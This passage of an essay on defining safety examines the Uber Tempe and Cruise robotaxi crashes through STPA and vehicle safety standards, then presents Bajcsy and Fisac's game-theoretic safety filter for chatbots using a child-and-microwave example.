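| Missing | The operator does not brake or steer while the car heads for a person |
| Causes a hazard | Uber's management has Volvo's emergency brake switched off during automated driving without an equivalent replacement |
| Too late | The software sounds the alarm and plans to slow down only after a one-second pause |
| Stopped too soon | Uber's management withdraws the second operator while the software still cannot anticipate people crossing away from crosswalks |

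In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios that explain why a controller would act in this way. In one scenario, the operator begins to trust the car after many uneventful trips and glances at her phone. Nothing in the car reacts, and no supervisor calls her in the next day, so she does it again and for longer. The tablet in front of her shows the route, but not that the software has relabelled an object ahead several times in three seconds. Then the software makes a mistake while she is looking at her phone. Uber's phone ban was the right rule for this scenario, but the company hardly enforced it.

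In another scenario, the software and the operator were each other's backup. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they left the hardest emergencies to the operator, while she relied on the software to handle the road. Neither the operator nor the software got any warning that the backup was missing.

A third scenario concerns what the company knew. Uber's instructors trained operators to watch for people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. But the software's designers had not accounted for such people. A review comparing the training course with the software's assumptions could have found the mismatch.

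Each scenario leads to further constraints. Uber's changes after the crash correspond to them quite closely.

| Constraint | What Uber changed |
|---|---|
| Something must react when the operator looks away | A camera detects when she looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
| The operator must not have to look away to take notes | A second operator does this |
| The software must follow an object's movement whatever its label | It keeps all earlier positions and can predict crossings away from crosswalks |
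| Braking must start as soon as the software detects an emergency | There is no pause, and the car also brakes hard just to soften an impact |
| Nobody may disable a safety function without an equivalent replacement | Volvo's warning and emergency brake stay on |

This agreement isn't strong evidence for STPA, because anyone who writes such an analysis after an accident knows where to look. It does show that the method's questions lead to parts of the system that engineers and managers can change.

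### What a search for faulty parts would miss

The NTSB found no defect in the Volvo's brakes, lights, tires or other major mechanical systems. Both the one-second pause and the arrangement that switched off Volvo's emergency brake worked as designed. Someone looking for faulty parts would therefore have stopped at the operator and the software that classified objects.

If the company had dismissed the operator, her replacement would have had the same boring task and the same unwatched camera. Given the 18 earlier violations, the replacement might well have picked up a phone too.

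Correcting the classification would have helped more. In a simulation by Uber, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But fixing only the classification would have left the pause in place for the next object the software misread. A bent bollard leaning into the lane might be such an object, and one of Uber's test cars had already hit one.

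This was only loosely an accident without a broken part, because the software misjudged Herzberg. But its designers expected such errors in a system under development and relied on other protection to catch them. The NTSB similarly says that the danger from the software's limits depended on how many independent layers of protection remained. Uber had removed or weakened several of these layers, each for a reason that made sense by itself.

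### From test cars to general-purpose AI

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies Leveson's ideas to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. The report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", such as dangerous information. It defines a system as one or more AI models with additions such as a user interface or a content filter. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the user and everyone else involved. A comparable definition for the Tempe car would include the software and the tablet but not the operator, her supervisors or the decision to put only one operator in the car.

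Like Leveson, he warns against confusing reliability with safety, and adds that a system can be safe even if some of its parts are unreliable. A weather model, for example, may be wrong fairly often without endangering a flight, because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. On this view, more protection around Uber's unreliable software could have made the test safe enough without improving the software itself.

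Dobbe acknowledges that the experts recommend system safety approaches, though not in their executive summary, and that their definition also mentions malicious use and high-stakes settings. So his criticism is mostly about emphasis, but the emphasis matters if governments turn the definition into rules, because a rule about outputs would not have required Uber to watch its operators.

I find it harder to accept Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. If only whole systems can be safe or unsafe, a general-purpose model by itself is neither, and someone might still build a safe system around it. His practical argument is better. A general-purpose model ends up in settings too complex for anyone to analyse, so he recommends simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

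Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach similar conclusions from the history of disasters, including Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance.) They draw six lessons that they think AI developers have yet to learn:

- Organisations underestimate risks, especially those that arise when parts interact.
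- Incentives reward growth and speed more than caution.
- Constant rush uses up safety margins.
- People hide bad news when their employer doesn't want to hear it.
- Safe components do not add up to a safe system.
- Designers and managers pass difficult decisions, and later the blame, to operators and users.

Kroll and colleagues use Tempe as their example for the last lesson. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a wider failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact. They add that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of what is happening when they aren't in control. The NTSB agrees that people monitor automation poorly, but it also found that this operator would probably have had time to react if she had watched the road, so she was partly to blame.

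Other lessons also fit, since running more cars with one operator each is the kind of incentive they describe. But they chose their cases from known disasters, and many rushed, ambitious organisations never have one. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to look for, but not for estimating how much any one factor raises the risk.

Researchers have since applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers currently base their safety arguments on less structured analyses. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of harm that such analyses may miss.

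### Completeness and probability

No one can prove that a hazard analysis is complete. An analyst can examine only the controllers and commands in the model, and someone has to decide what the model includes. If Uber's engineers had left out the State of Arizona, or the supervisors who didn't watch the videos, no later step would have added them. Loss scenarios also depend on what the analyst knows. The four possibilities would have led almost anyone to write "the software does not brake for a person", but only someone who knew the code could have added "because a new label deletes her earlier positions".

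Defenders of STPA can reply that this applies to every method, and that a systematic search leaves fewer gaps than a discussion among experts. It also produces a record that other people can check, because it links each unsafe control action to a hazard and each hazard to a loss. Some practical evidence comes from a pilot study at Google, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the study concerned the reliability of an online service, and the estimate is counterfactual.

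A more serious limitation is that STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. It can show that an inattentive operator is dangerous, but not how likely an accident is. Someone who defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk needs to know that likelihood to decide whether the car is safe enough.

In a partial reply, Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers often multiply failure probabilities that someone only assumed were low, then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. Suppose Uber's software missed one crossing pedestrian in 1,000, and an analyst assumed that operators look away 1% of the time. Both would then fail in 1 of 100,000 encounters. On the night of the crash, the operator looked away 34% of the time, which would raise the figure to about 1 in 2,900. The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent, but research the NTSB cites suggests they aren't. People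 notice a machine's failures less often when those failures are rare, so better software may make operators less attentive.

This is a good reason to distrust such numbers, but it doesn't help a company choose between a second operator and better sensors. Engineers can combine the approaches, using STPA to find the constraints and numerical targets such as integrity levels to specify how dependably equipment must enforce them. Those targets don't cover the constraints on people's behaviour. Uber's new camera reacts only when an operator has looked away for several seconds, and even at 25 mph, the top speed in Uber's later tests, a car travels about 11 metres each second.

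## The 2023 robotaxi accident in San Francisco: a proposal to redefine "safe"

The Tempe test car had an operator who could have braked, but by 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying paying passengers around San Francisco in cars with no driver. On 2 October that year, one of these robotaxis hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

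The accident is a hard case for road vehicle safety standards because investigators found nothing broken in the robotaxi and another driver had hit the pedestrian first. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses this and other incidents to argue that the standards need a new definition of safety. Philip Koopman is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen works at the University of Miami's law school.

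### Two collisions and a second movement

Most of the known facts come from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges their timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

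The empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph |
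| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has sped up to about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan meet, but it does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
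| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is out of step with the others and begins to stop the car |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

In its statement on the reports, Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable. Exponent, however, calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. No human driver reacts that fast, but Koopman points out that the software had earlier warnings. It had tracked her as she came to a halt in traffic, and a camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her a few feet away. The robotaxi held its speed for about a second after that and then accelerated slightly.

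The second movement is harder to defend. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, which it treated as less severe. It wrongly classified this impact as a side impact because the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from registering this. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

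Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), waiting for their confirmation or keeping a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

### The definitions in three standards

Koopman and Widen compare three standards that developers of automated vehicles use.

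| Standard | Meaning of safety | Dangers it covers | Damage that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Absence of unreasonable risk | Failures, and behaviour that departs from the design intent | Injury to people |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Absence of unreasonable risk | Gaps in the specification and limits of the technology | Injury to people |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Acceptable overall risk, as defined in a safety case | Any that could lead to a loss | Injury to people or animals; damage to property or the environment |

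In ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", which resembles Guide 51's appeal to the values of society. The rest of the definition is narrower than Guide 51's because it only covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. This implies that a vehicle that perfectly carries out its design is safe.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise accident, so on a strict reading ISO 26262 would not apply. A broader reading could cover the second movement, because Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that pulling over was not the desired response, which means the car departed from its design intent. That reading doesn't cover the acceleration towards the pedestrian, when the car more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane. The software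 predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she was, so the car drove as its designers intended.

In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues had already argued that following ISO 26262 does not make a product safe, because hazards can also arise when nothing malfunctions. Some of them worked at the car parts maker Continental, which was developing a fully automated vehicle. They applied STPA to that vehicle and found 176 hazards and 129 unsafe scenarios. One accident on their list is a collision caused by a wrong driving strategy, and speeding up towards a pedestrian fits that description.

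ISO 21448 fits the accident much better. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits of the technology that become dangerous under certain conditions. The Cruise robotaxi had both. Its lidar could not detect a person right in front of the bumper, and its specification allowed it to move after a collision before anyone had located the pedestrian.

However, ISO 21448 relies on developers finding and dealing with enough dangerous situations before release to make the remaining risk reasonable. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is possible if the dangers are "heavy-tailed", meaning that there are very many and each is very rare. Suppose there are 1,000 such dangers, and each occurs once in a billion miles. One of them then occurs every million miles on average. A developer who fixes ten of them after ten accidents still has 990 left, and the average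 hardly changes.

Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. They were probably right that this exact sequence was rare. Cruise estimated that the fault in its collision software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled systems had driven 100 miles a day, that rate would have meant one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Neither ISO standard gives a number for deciding whether this risk is unreasonable.

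The International Organization for Standardization has since extended this approach to the AI components of vehicles in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It covers inadequate output from these components, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The Cruise software predicted people's movements with a learned model, so this analysis would apply to its failure to anticipate the first collision. The document still focuses on dangerous behaviour by the vehicle.

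### What the driver used to do

Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is in situations where the hazard could cause harm, and by its controllability. Controllability is how well the people involved, usually the driver, can still prevent the harm. For example, a fault that makes a car drift slowly out of its lane is fairly easy to control, because most drivers will steer back. The equipment has to meet less demanding requirements when a hazard is more controllable.

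A robotaxi has no driver to correct its steering. The remote staff in Arizona saw delayed video of a movement that lasted about seven seconds, and the woman under the car could do nothing. An engineer who counted controllability as reducing the risk here would be relying on people who weren't there or couldn't act.

The operational design domain raises a similar problem. This is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to operate safely, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Safety standards traditionally rely on a person to keep the system within those limits, as when a pilot decides not to fly into a storm. A driverless car has to detect by itself that it has left its domain and then respond reasonably.

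Machine-learning software has difficulty detecting that it has left its domain because the important difference may be missing from its training data. Koopman and Widen give the example of a construction worker in yellow clothes. If the training pictures include too few people in yellow, the software may not recognise that the worker is directing traffic, or even that the worker is a person. It then has no evidence that it has left its domain.

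Doing something reasonable can be hard too. A common approach is to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The Cruise robotaxi was attempting this when it dragged the pedestrian.

### The safety case

UL 4600 covers the whole system and a wider range of losses than the two ISO standards. It also requires developers to monitor safety indicators after release and keep reducing risks. Its central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

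But whoever writes a safety case decides what "safe" means in it. A safety case for Cruise's fleet might have relied on the company's overall record, since the accident was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Another might have required evidence that a car never moves after a collision until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. UL 4600 allows both, but only the second would have exposed the problem before October 2023.

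Monitoring after release also depends on honest reporting. By the morning after the accident, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but didn't mention it, and connection problems interrupted several showings. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

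Two of Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty (Fortune, 2024). It also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

### Safety as meeting every constraint

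Koopman and Widen propose that a system count as acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A constraint is any limit that stakeholders require. Reducing risk far enough will usually be one constraint, and others can come from law or ethics.

In mathematical terms, the usual approach looks for a design *x* whose total risk *R* stays below a limit *r*:

R(x) ≤ r

The proposal adds further conditions that the same design has to meet:

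R(x) ≤ r, g₁(x) ≤ c₁, g₂(x) ≤ c₂, and so on

Each *g* is a quantity that a constraint limits, such as the number of fire engines that robotaxis block in a year, and each *c* is its limit. A very low *R* cannot make up for a *g* that exceeds its *c*.

This resembles Leveson's view of safety as enforced constraints, but she derives the constraints from the losses a system must avoid. Koopman and Widen also accept constraints from outside that may not prevent any particular loss. They broaden "loss" to include harm to society, such as a delayed ambulance, regardless of who is to blame. They also broaden "risk" to include patterns of losses, because several small losses can matter more together than separately.

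The incidents they list show what each part is for.

| Part of the proposal | Incident |
|---|---|
| Losses include harm to society | San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work; the fire department's count later reached 74 |
| Risk includes patterns of losses | 11 of those 74 cases occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district |
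| A car must stay acceptably safe outside its intended conditions | Many robotaxis stopped in the street at once, reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile network |
| Constraints can come from the law | A driver-assistance system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, as its developer had programmed it to do |

The first row is the strongest argument for change. When a robotaxi stops because its software can't determine a next move, a fire crew that has to deal with it gets to the fire later. Under ISO 26262, however, there is no harm to analyse, because the robotaxi has avoided a crash and nobody has shown that any of the 74 cases injured a person.

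The evidence for the Tenderloin is weaker. The district had eleven of the cases, or 15%, which is a lot for a small area, but Koopman and Widen acknowledge that it is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency services. No one can tell whether its residents bore more than their share of the risk without knowing the district's share of emergency calls and of robotaxi traffic.

The Cruise car's driving before the accident might fail a legal constraint. California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action as necessary. Koopman argues that accelerating towards the pedestrian was inconsistent with this rule. Cruise could reply that the rule allows actions other than slowing down and that the pedestrian was out of the way in time. Two weeks after the accident, NHTSA began to investigate whether Cruise's cars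 were cautious enough around pedestrians, partly because of reports that they had encroached on people in crosswalks. It closed the investigation with a recall that dealt with the cars' behaviour after a collision.

Koopman and Widen asked in 2024 what robotaxis would do if a disaster cut the power to traffic lights or disrupted communications. In December 2025, robotaxis reportedly stalled in San Francisco during a power cut, which fits the proposal well. One stalled car is a nuisance, but a power cut can affect a whole fleet when emergency services are busiest. An analysis that treats each car's failure as a separate event would underestimate this risk. The question didn't take much foresight, though, since the city had already seen mass strandings in 2023.

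### Half the injuries, all in one neighbourhood

Developers of robotaxis often promote a simpler test, called positive risk balance. A fleet passes if it causes less harm on average than human drivers would. According to Koopman and Widen, Waymo and Cruise have both used this as their main criterion when presenting their safety to the public.

In a hypothetical city of ten neighbourhoods with equal traffic, human drivers injure 100 people a year, ten in each neighbourhood. A company offers to replace the drivers with one of two driverless fleets.

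| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the whole city | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Injuries in the worst neighbourhood | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Injuries in each other neighbourhood | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Passes positive risk balance | | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves no neighbourhood worse off | | No | Yes |

Fleet A halves the number of injuries, but all the remaining injuries happen in one neighbourhood, where the risk is five times as high as before. Perhaps its software handles the narrow streets there poorly. Fleet A achieves a positive risk balance but violates the constraint that no neighbourhood may be worse off than with human drivers. Fleet B meets that constraint but has ten more injuries a year citywide than Fleet A.

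The company might also keep fleet A out of the neighbourhood with the narrow streets. Human drivers would then injure ten people there, and nobody would be hurt elsewhere. This is better than either fleet on both tests. By applying the constraint, the company finds an easy improvement that it would have missed if it had looked only at the city-wide total.

### Who decides on the constraints

Koopman and Widen require developers to identify the people losses might affect, but they don't say what happens when these people disagree, as the state and the city did in San Francisco. State regulators had allowed Cruise to operate without safety drivers and to charge for rides, while the city complained that its cars blocked streets and emergency crews. A week after the latest state approval, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the state asked the company to scale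 back.

Under the proposal, the fire department is plainly a stakeholder. It is less clear whether its complaint creates a constraint that Cruise must meet, or whether the state can overrule it. The law settles some of these questions, for example by requiring drivers to yield to fire trucks. On the rest, a company that chooses its own stakeholders would have nearly as much freedom as someone writing a safety case has now. A regulator could limit that freedom by publishing a minimum list of constraints.

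Constraints can also conflict. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise to design cars that clear the lane quickly after a collision. "Do not block traffic" and "do not move until you know where the pedestrian is" are both sensible constraints, but a car that has hit a pedestrian cannot always obey both. Someone has to rank them in advance, and the ranking is easy in this case because a traffic jam does less harm than a car dragging someone along the road.

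### Whether anything would still be safe

A system can meet every constraint without being perfect, because a constraint can allow some failures, say, one blocked fire engine per 10,000 emergency calls. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the mistakes on their list. Koopman also accepts that road travel is never perfectly safe and that another serious accident with an automated vehicle is inevitable.

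Some constraints don't exist yet when a car goes on the road, because courts haven't yet decided the relevant cases. An acceptable car could therefore become unacceptable without any change to it. Koopman and Widen would continue safety engineering for the whole life of the system, with updates as new problems appear. They would also write "acceptable safety" instead of using "safe" on its own, which is close to the advice in Guide 51.

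### The number of deaths as the test

Supporters of positive risk balance can argue that any other rule leads to more deaths. Koopman and Widen themselves imagine automated vehicles that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, 20 of them pedestrians. The new vehicles would kill 50, 40 of them pedestrians. A constraint that protects pedestrians would keep these vehicles off the road, and 50 more people would die each year.

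That is a very large sacrifice, and it would be hard to justify if there were no third option. Koopman and Widen say only that some stakeholders would find the outcome problematic. Their reasoning is more persuasive when developers can still change the design, for example by making the cars slow down near pedestrians, because a constraint then gives them a reason to do so.

A count of deaths is also hard to use when a company first asks for permission to operate. In the United States, human drivers cause very roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles. The effect on total deaths also depends on what robotaxis replace. If they draw passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, total deaths could rise even if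 each robotaxi is as safe as a human-driven car.

Cruise's chief executive relied on the fleet's average safety when he decided to keep it running after the accident. According to Koopman, he called the accident an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. The driverless cars kept operating in other cities with the same collision software until 26 October.

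## A chatbot, a child and a microwave: safety as the continued satisfaction of critical needs

In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac defined safety as "the continued satisfaction of the human's critical needs at all times". By this definition, a good average record does not make a fleet of cars safe, because a million uneventful trips do not make up for one person trapped under a car.

Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon University and Jaime Fisac at Princeton work on robots. Both use methods from control engineering that keep aircraft apart and stop automated cars from hitting things, and they want to apply these methods to conversations. In their main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave, where it can spark and start a fire. Telling the child to take a microwave-safe bowl would have prevented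 this.

As with the painkiller dose, an output filter would find nothing wrong with "take a bowl", which appears in thousands of recipes.

### Needs and values

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish between people's values and their needs. Values concern what someone would like more of, such as quick, friendly or thorough answers. A critical need is something a person can't do without, such as a working liver. Mathematically, values become an objective that the AI maximizes, and needs become constraints that it must always satisfy.

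Some invented numbers show why this matters. A developer gives "take a bowl" 10 points for helpfulness and "take a microwave-safe bowl" 8, because the child has to look for a label. One in 1,000 children who hear the shorter sentence starts a fire, and the developer deducts 1,000 points for a fire. The shorter sentence then has an expected score of

10 − 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 9

and beats the longer one, which causes no fires. With a deduction of 10,000 points, it would score 0 and lose. The developer therefore has to put a price on a fire, and too low a price selects the dangerous sentence. With a constraint, the developer first removes every sentence that can lead to a fire and then picks the most helpful of the rest.

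Koopman and Widen's constraints work in the same way, but they can come from anyone with a stake in the system, including a fire department whose engines have been blocked by robotaxis. Bajcsy and Fisac's constraints come from the needs of the person using the AI. Their model includes only one human, so an engineer would have to extend it to cover a neighbour whose flat catches fire.

They call a system safety-critical if the interaction can lead to the violation of a critical need. An ordinary chatbot can meet this condition, for example by giving investment advice that ruins someone financially.

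### States, actions and failures

The formal version treats a conversation as a game in which each side knows only part of the situation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the microwave example |
|---|---|---|
| s | World state | What the bowl is made of, whether the microwave is on |
| h | The human's internal state: beliefs and intentions | The child wants to eat and does not know that metal can spark |
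| z | The AI's internal state: its picture of the whole interaction | The conversation so far, with no word about the bowl's material |
| a | The AI's action | The chatbot's next sentence |
| b | The human's action | A reply, or putting a bowl in the microwave |
| B(z) | The human actions that the AI considers possible | Picking up any bowl in the kitchen |
| T | True failure set: states of the world and the human that violate a critical need | The child has a burn |
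| F | Inferred failure set: internal states in which the AI assesses that such a violation may have happened | The child may have a burn |

For a chatbot, z can be the list of numbers into which a language model encodes the conversation. It stands for a set of possibilities. If the child has only written "Okay, done!", the bowl may be ceramic, glass or metal, and z is compatible with all three. After each round, the AI updates this state:

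next z = f(z, a, b, o)

Here o is anything else the AI observes, such as a photo of the kitchen, and f is the AI's world model, the rule for how its picture of the situation changes.

The designers decide how wide B(z) is. It can include everything a person could physically do, or only what a reasonable person would do. This choice is part of the system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to operate.

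Because the true failure set T includes the human's internal state, psychological harm can count even when nothing in the room has changed. But the AI often cannot observe T. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, whereas a chatbot that makes a racist remark may get no sign of what it did to the reader. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore state the requirement in terms of the inferred set:

z is outside F at every moment

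Bajcsy and Fisac use an example to suggest that a language model could recognise such failures. They showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a user says their parents aren't home and asks how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the user to pour the kernels into a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it for about four minutes. GPT-4 replied that harm was possible because the bowl or plate might not be microwave-safe, steam could build up under the plate, and four minutes might be too long. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal. It is also an easy case, since warnings about microwaves are common on the internet.

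### How close the system comes to failure

A safety margin, written ℓ(z), measures how far the system is from failure. It is negative inside F and zero or positive outside. In some settings the margin has a natural unit. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a later paper by Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The margin is then the balance minus that cost. Kitchen accidents have no obvious unit, so only the sign of the margin has a clear meaning there.

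A situation can be unsafe even while the margin is still positive. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a survey of such methods in robotics, give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In the kitchen, nobody has been burned yet, but there is a metal bowl in the microwave and the child is about to press the start button without looking at the screen, so the chatbot can no longer prevent a burn.

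Bajcsy and Fisac therefore look for the maximal safe set, which they call Ω. A starting state belongs to Ω if the AI has some policy that keeps z outside F forever, whatever the human does within B(z). A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the current state, so the chatbot can react to what the child says instead of planning every sentence in advance.

The value function V turns this into a number:

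V(z₀) = max over AI policies, min over human behaviour, min over time, of ℓ(z)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The minimum over time gives the lowest margin reached in any one course of events. A conversation with margins of 2, 1, −1 and 3 gets −1, because the later recovery doesn't undo the burn. The minimum over human behaviour then selects the course of events with the lowest such value among those the AI considers possible. The maximum selects the AI policy for which this worst case is least bad. If V is zero or more, the starting state is in Ω.

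Mathematically, this is a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who chooses the human's actions to cause a failure. The opponent lets us check whether any behaviour in B(z) could lead to harm, including an innocent mistake, so the child need not be malicious.

### Three things the chatbot could say

Suppose the starting margin is 2, and the chatbot has one sentence before the child uses the microwave. "Use a bowl" can end at −1 if the child picks a metal bowl or at 1 if the bowl is ceramic. "Use a microwave-safe bowl" ends at 1, as long as the child follows the instruction. The worst cases are:

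"Use a bowl": min(2, −1, 1) = −1

"Use a microwave-safe bowl": min(2, 1) = 1

The chatbot can choose either sentence, so the value is the larger result, max(−1, 1) = 1. The child starts in a safe state only because the second sentence is available, and a safety filter would block the first.

If the child may ignore instructions, they might put a metal bowl in the microwave whichever sentence the chatbot says, so the value falls to −1. The chatbot needs another option, such as asking the child to fetch an adult, which has a worst outcome of 0.5.

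| Sentence | Worst margin if the child follows instructions | Worst margin if the child may ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| "Use a bowl" | −1 | −1 |
| "Use a microwave-safe bowl" | 1 | −1 |
| "Fetch an adult" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with only the first two sentences | 1 | −1 |
| Value with all three | 1 | 0.5 |

The third option restores safety for the child who may ignore instructions about bowls. It changes nothing for the more obedient child, because the chatbot can already say a sentence with a better worst case.

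The value of 0.5 depends on the child fetching an adult even if they ignore advice about bowls. An adult must also be within reach, but in the popcorn conversation the parents are out. If no neighbour can help either, the value is −1 again.

If the chatbot refuses to answer, that may not protect the child, because a hungry child with a bag of popcorn can still use the microwave alone. Pandya and colleagues make the same point about driving, where an AI that refuses to steer when the car is heading for an obstacle can cause an accident.

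### The safety filter

An AI that always followed the policy with the best worst case would be tiresome to use. It might send for an adult whenever anyone mentioned food. Bajcsy and Fisac want the ordinary chatbot to do the talking and a safety filter to step in only when necessary. The filter has three parts:

- The fallback policy chooses actions only to avoid failure, however unhelpful they are.
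- The monitor takes the action that the ordinary chatbot proposes and checks whether the fallback policy could still prevent failure afterwards.
- The intervention scheme lets the action through if it passes this check and otherwise replaces it.

In the example with the obedient child, the chatbot proposes "use a bowl". The monitor returns −1, and the filter sends "use a microwave-safe bowl" instead. The filter can take the replacement from the fallback policy or look for the smallest change to the original sentence that passes the monitor. Both methods give the same result here, but in a long answer about popcorn, the smallest change would keep the rest of the recipe unchanged.

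With an exact solution to the game, the filter would be as permissive as possible, intervening only at the last moment when intervention still works. In the popcorn conversation, the chatbot tells the user to pour the kernels into a bowl before it mentions putting the bowl in the microwave. A perfect filter could allow that first instruction, because the chatbot can still ask what the bowl is made of in its next message. If children often act before they get the next instruction, B(z) should include that behavior, and the filter would have to intervene one message earlier.

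A poor fallback policy makes the filter stricter. If the only fallback is silence, the filter has to block "pour the kernels into a bowl", because a silent chatbot can't stop the child from microwaving a metal one. If the fallback can ask about the bowl, the filter can allow the same instruction. Improving what a chatbot does in an emergency can therefore make it more helpful the rest of the time.

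### What the theorem guarantees

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem states that z will never enter F, whatever the ordinary chatbot proposes, under these conditions:

- At the start, the monitor finds that the fallback policy can keep the system out of F.
- The human's actions always stay within B(z).
- The monitor predicts correctly whether the fallback policy will succeed.
- The AI's internal state changes as its world model f describes.

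The fallback policy works at the start. The filter accepts a proposed action only if the fallback policy will still work afterwards. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy's action, which the previous check already verified. So the fallback policy still works after every step, and the system never reaches a state from which failure is unavoidable.

The monitor requires no proof about the chatbot itself, which could be badly trained or replaced next month. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor for industrial plants has the same advantage, but this one depends on how well a language model can infer what is happening in a kitchen it can't observe.

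### Failures that the AI does not infer

The theorem concerns F, the failures that the AI infers, while the child's safety depends on T, the true ones. Staying out of F also keeps the system out of T if the possibilities that z represents always include the actual situation and the AI recognises every failure among them. Because F includes failures that "may have happened", a possible harm is enough to count, but only if the AI considers that possibility. If it doesn't consider a nut allergy, a child who has one could follow a recipe exactly and go into shock while z stays well outside F.

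Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measured this kind of failure in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A version with both a normal colour camera and a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A version with only the colour camera failed in 85% of trials. Colour images reveal little about temperature, so the filter's internal state contained little about it either.

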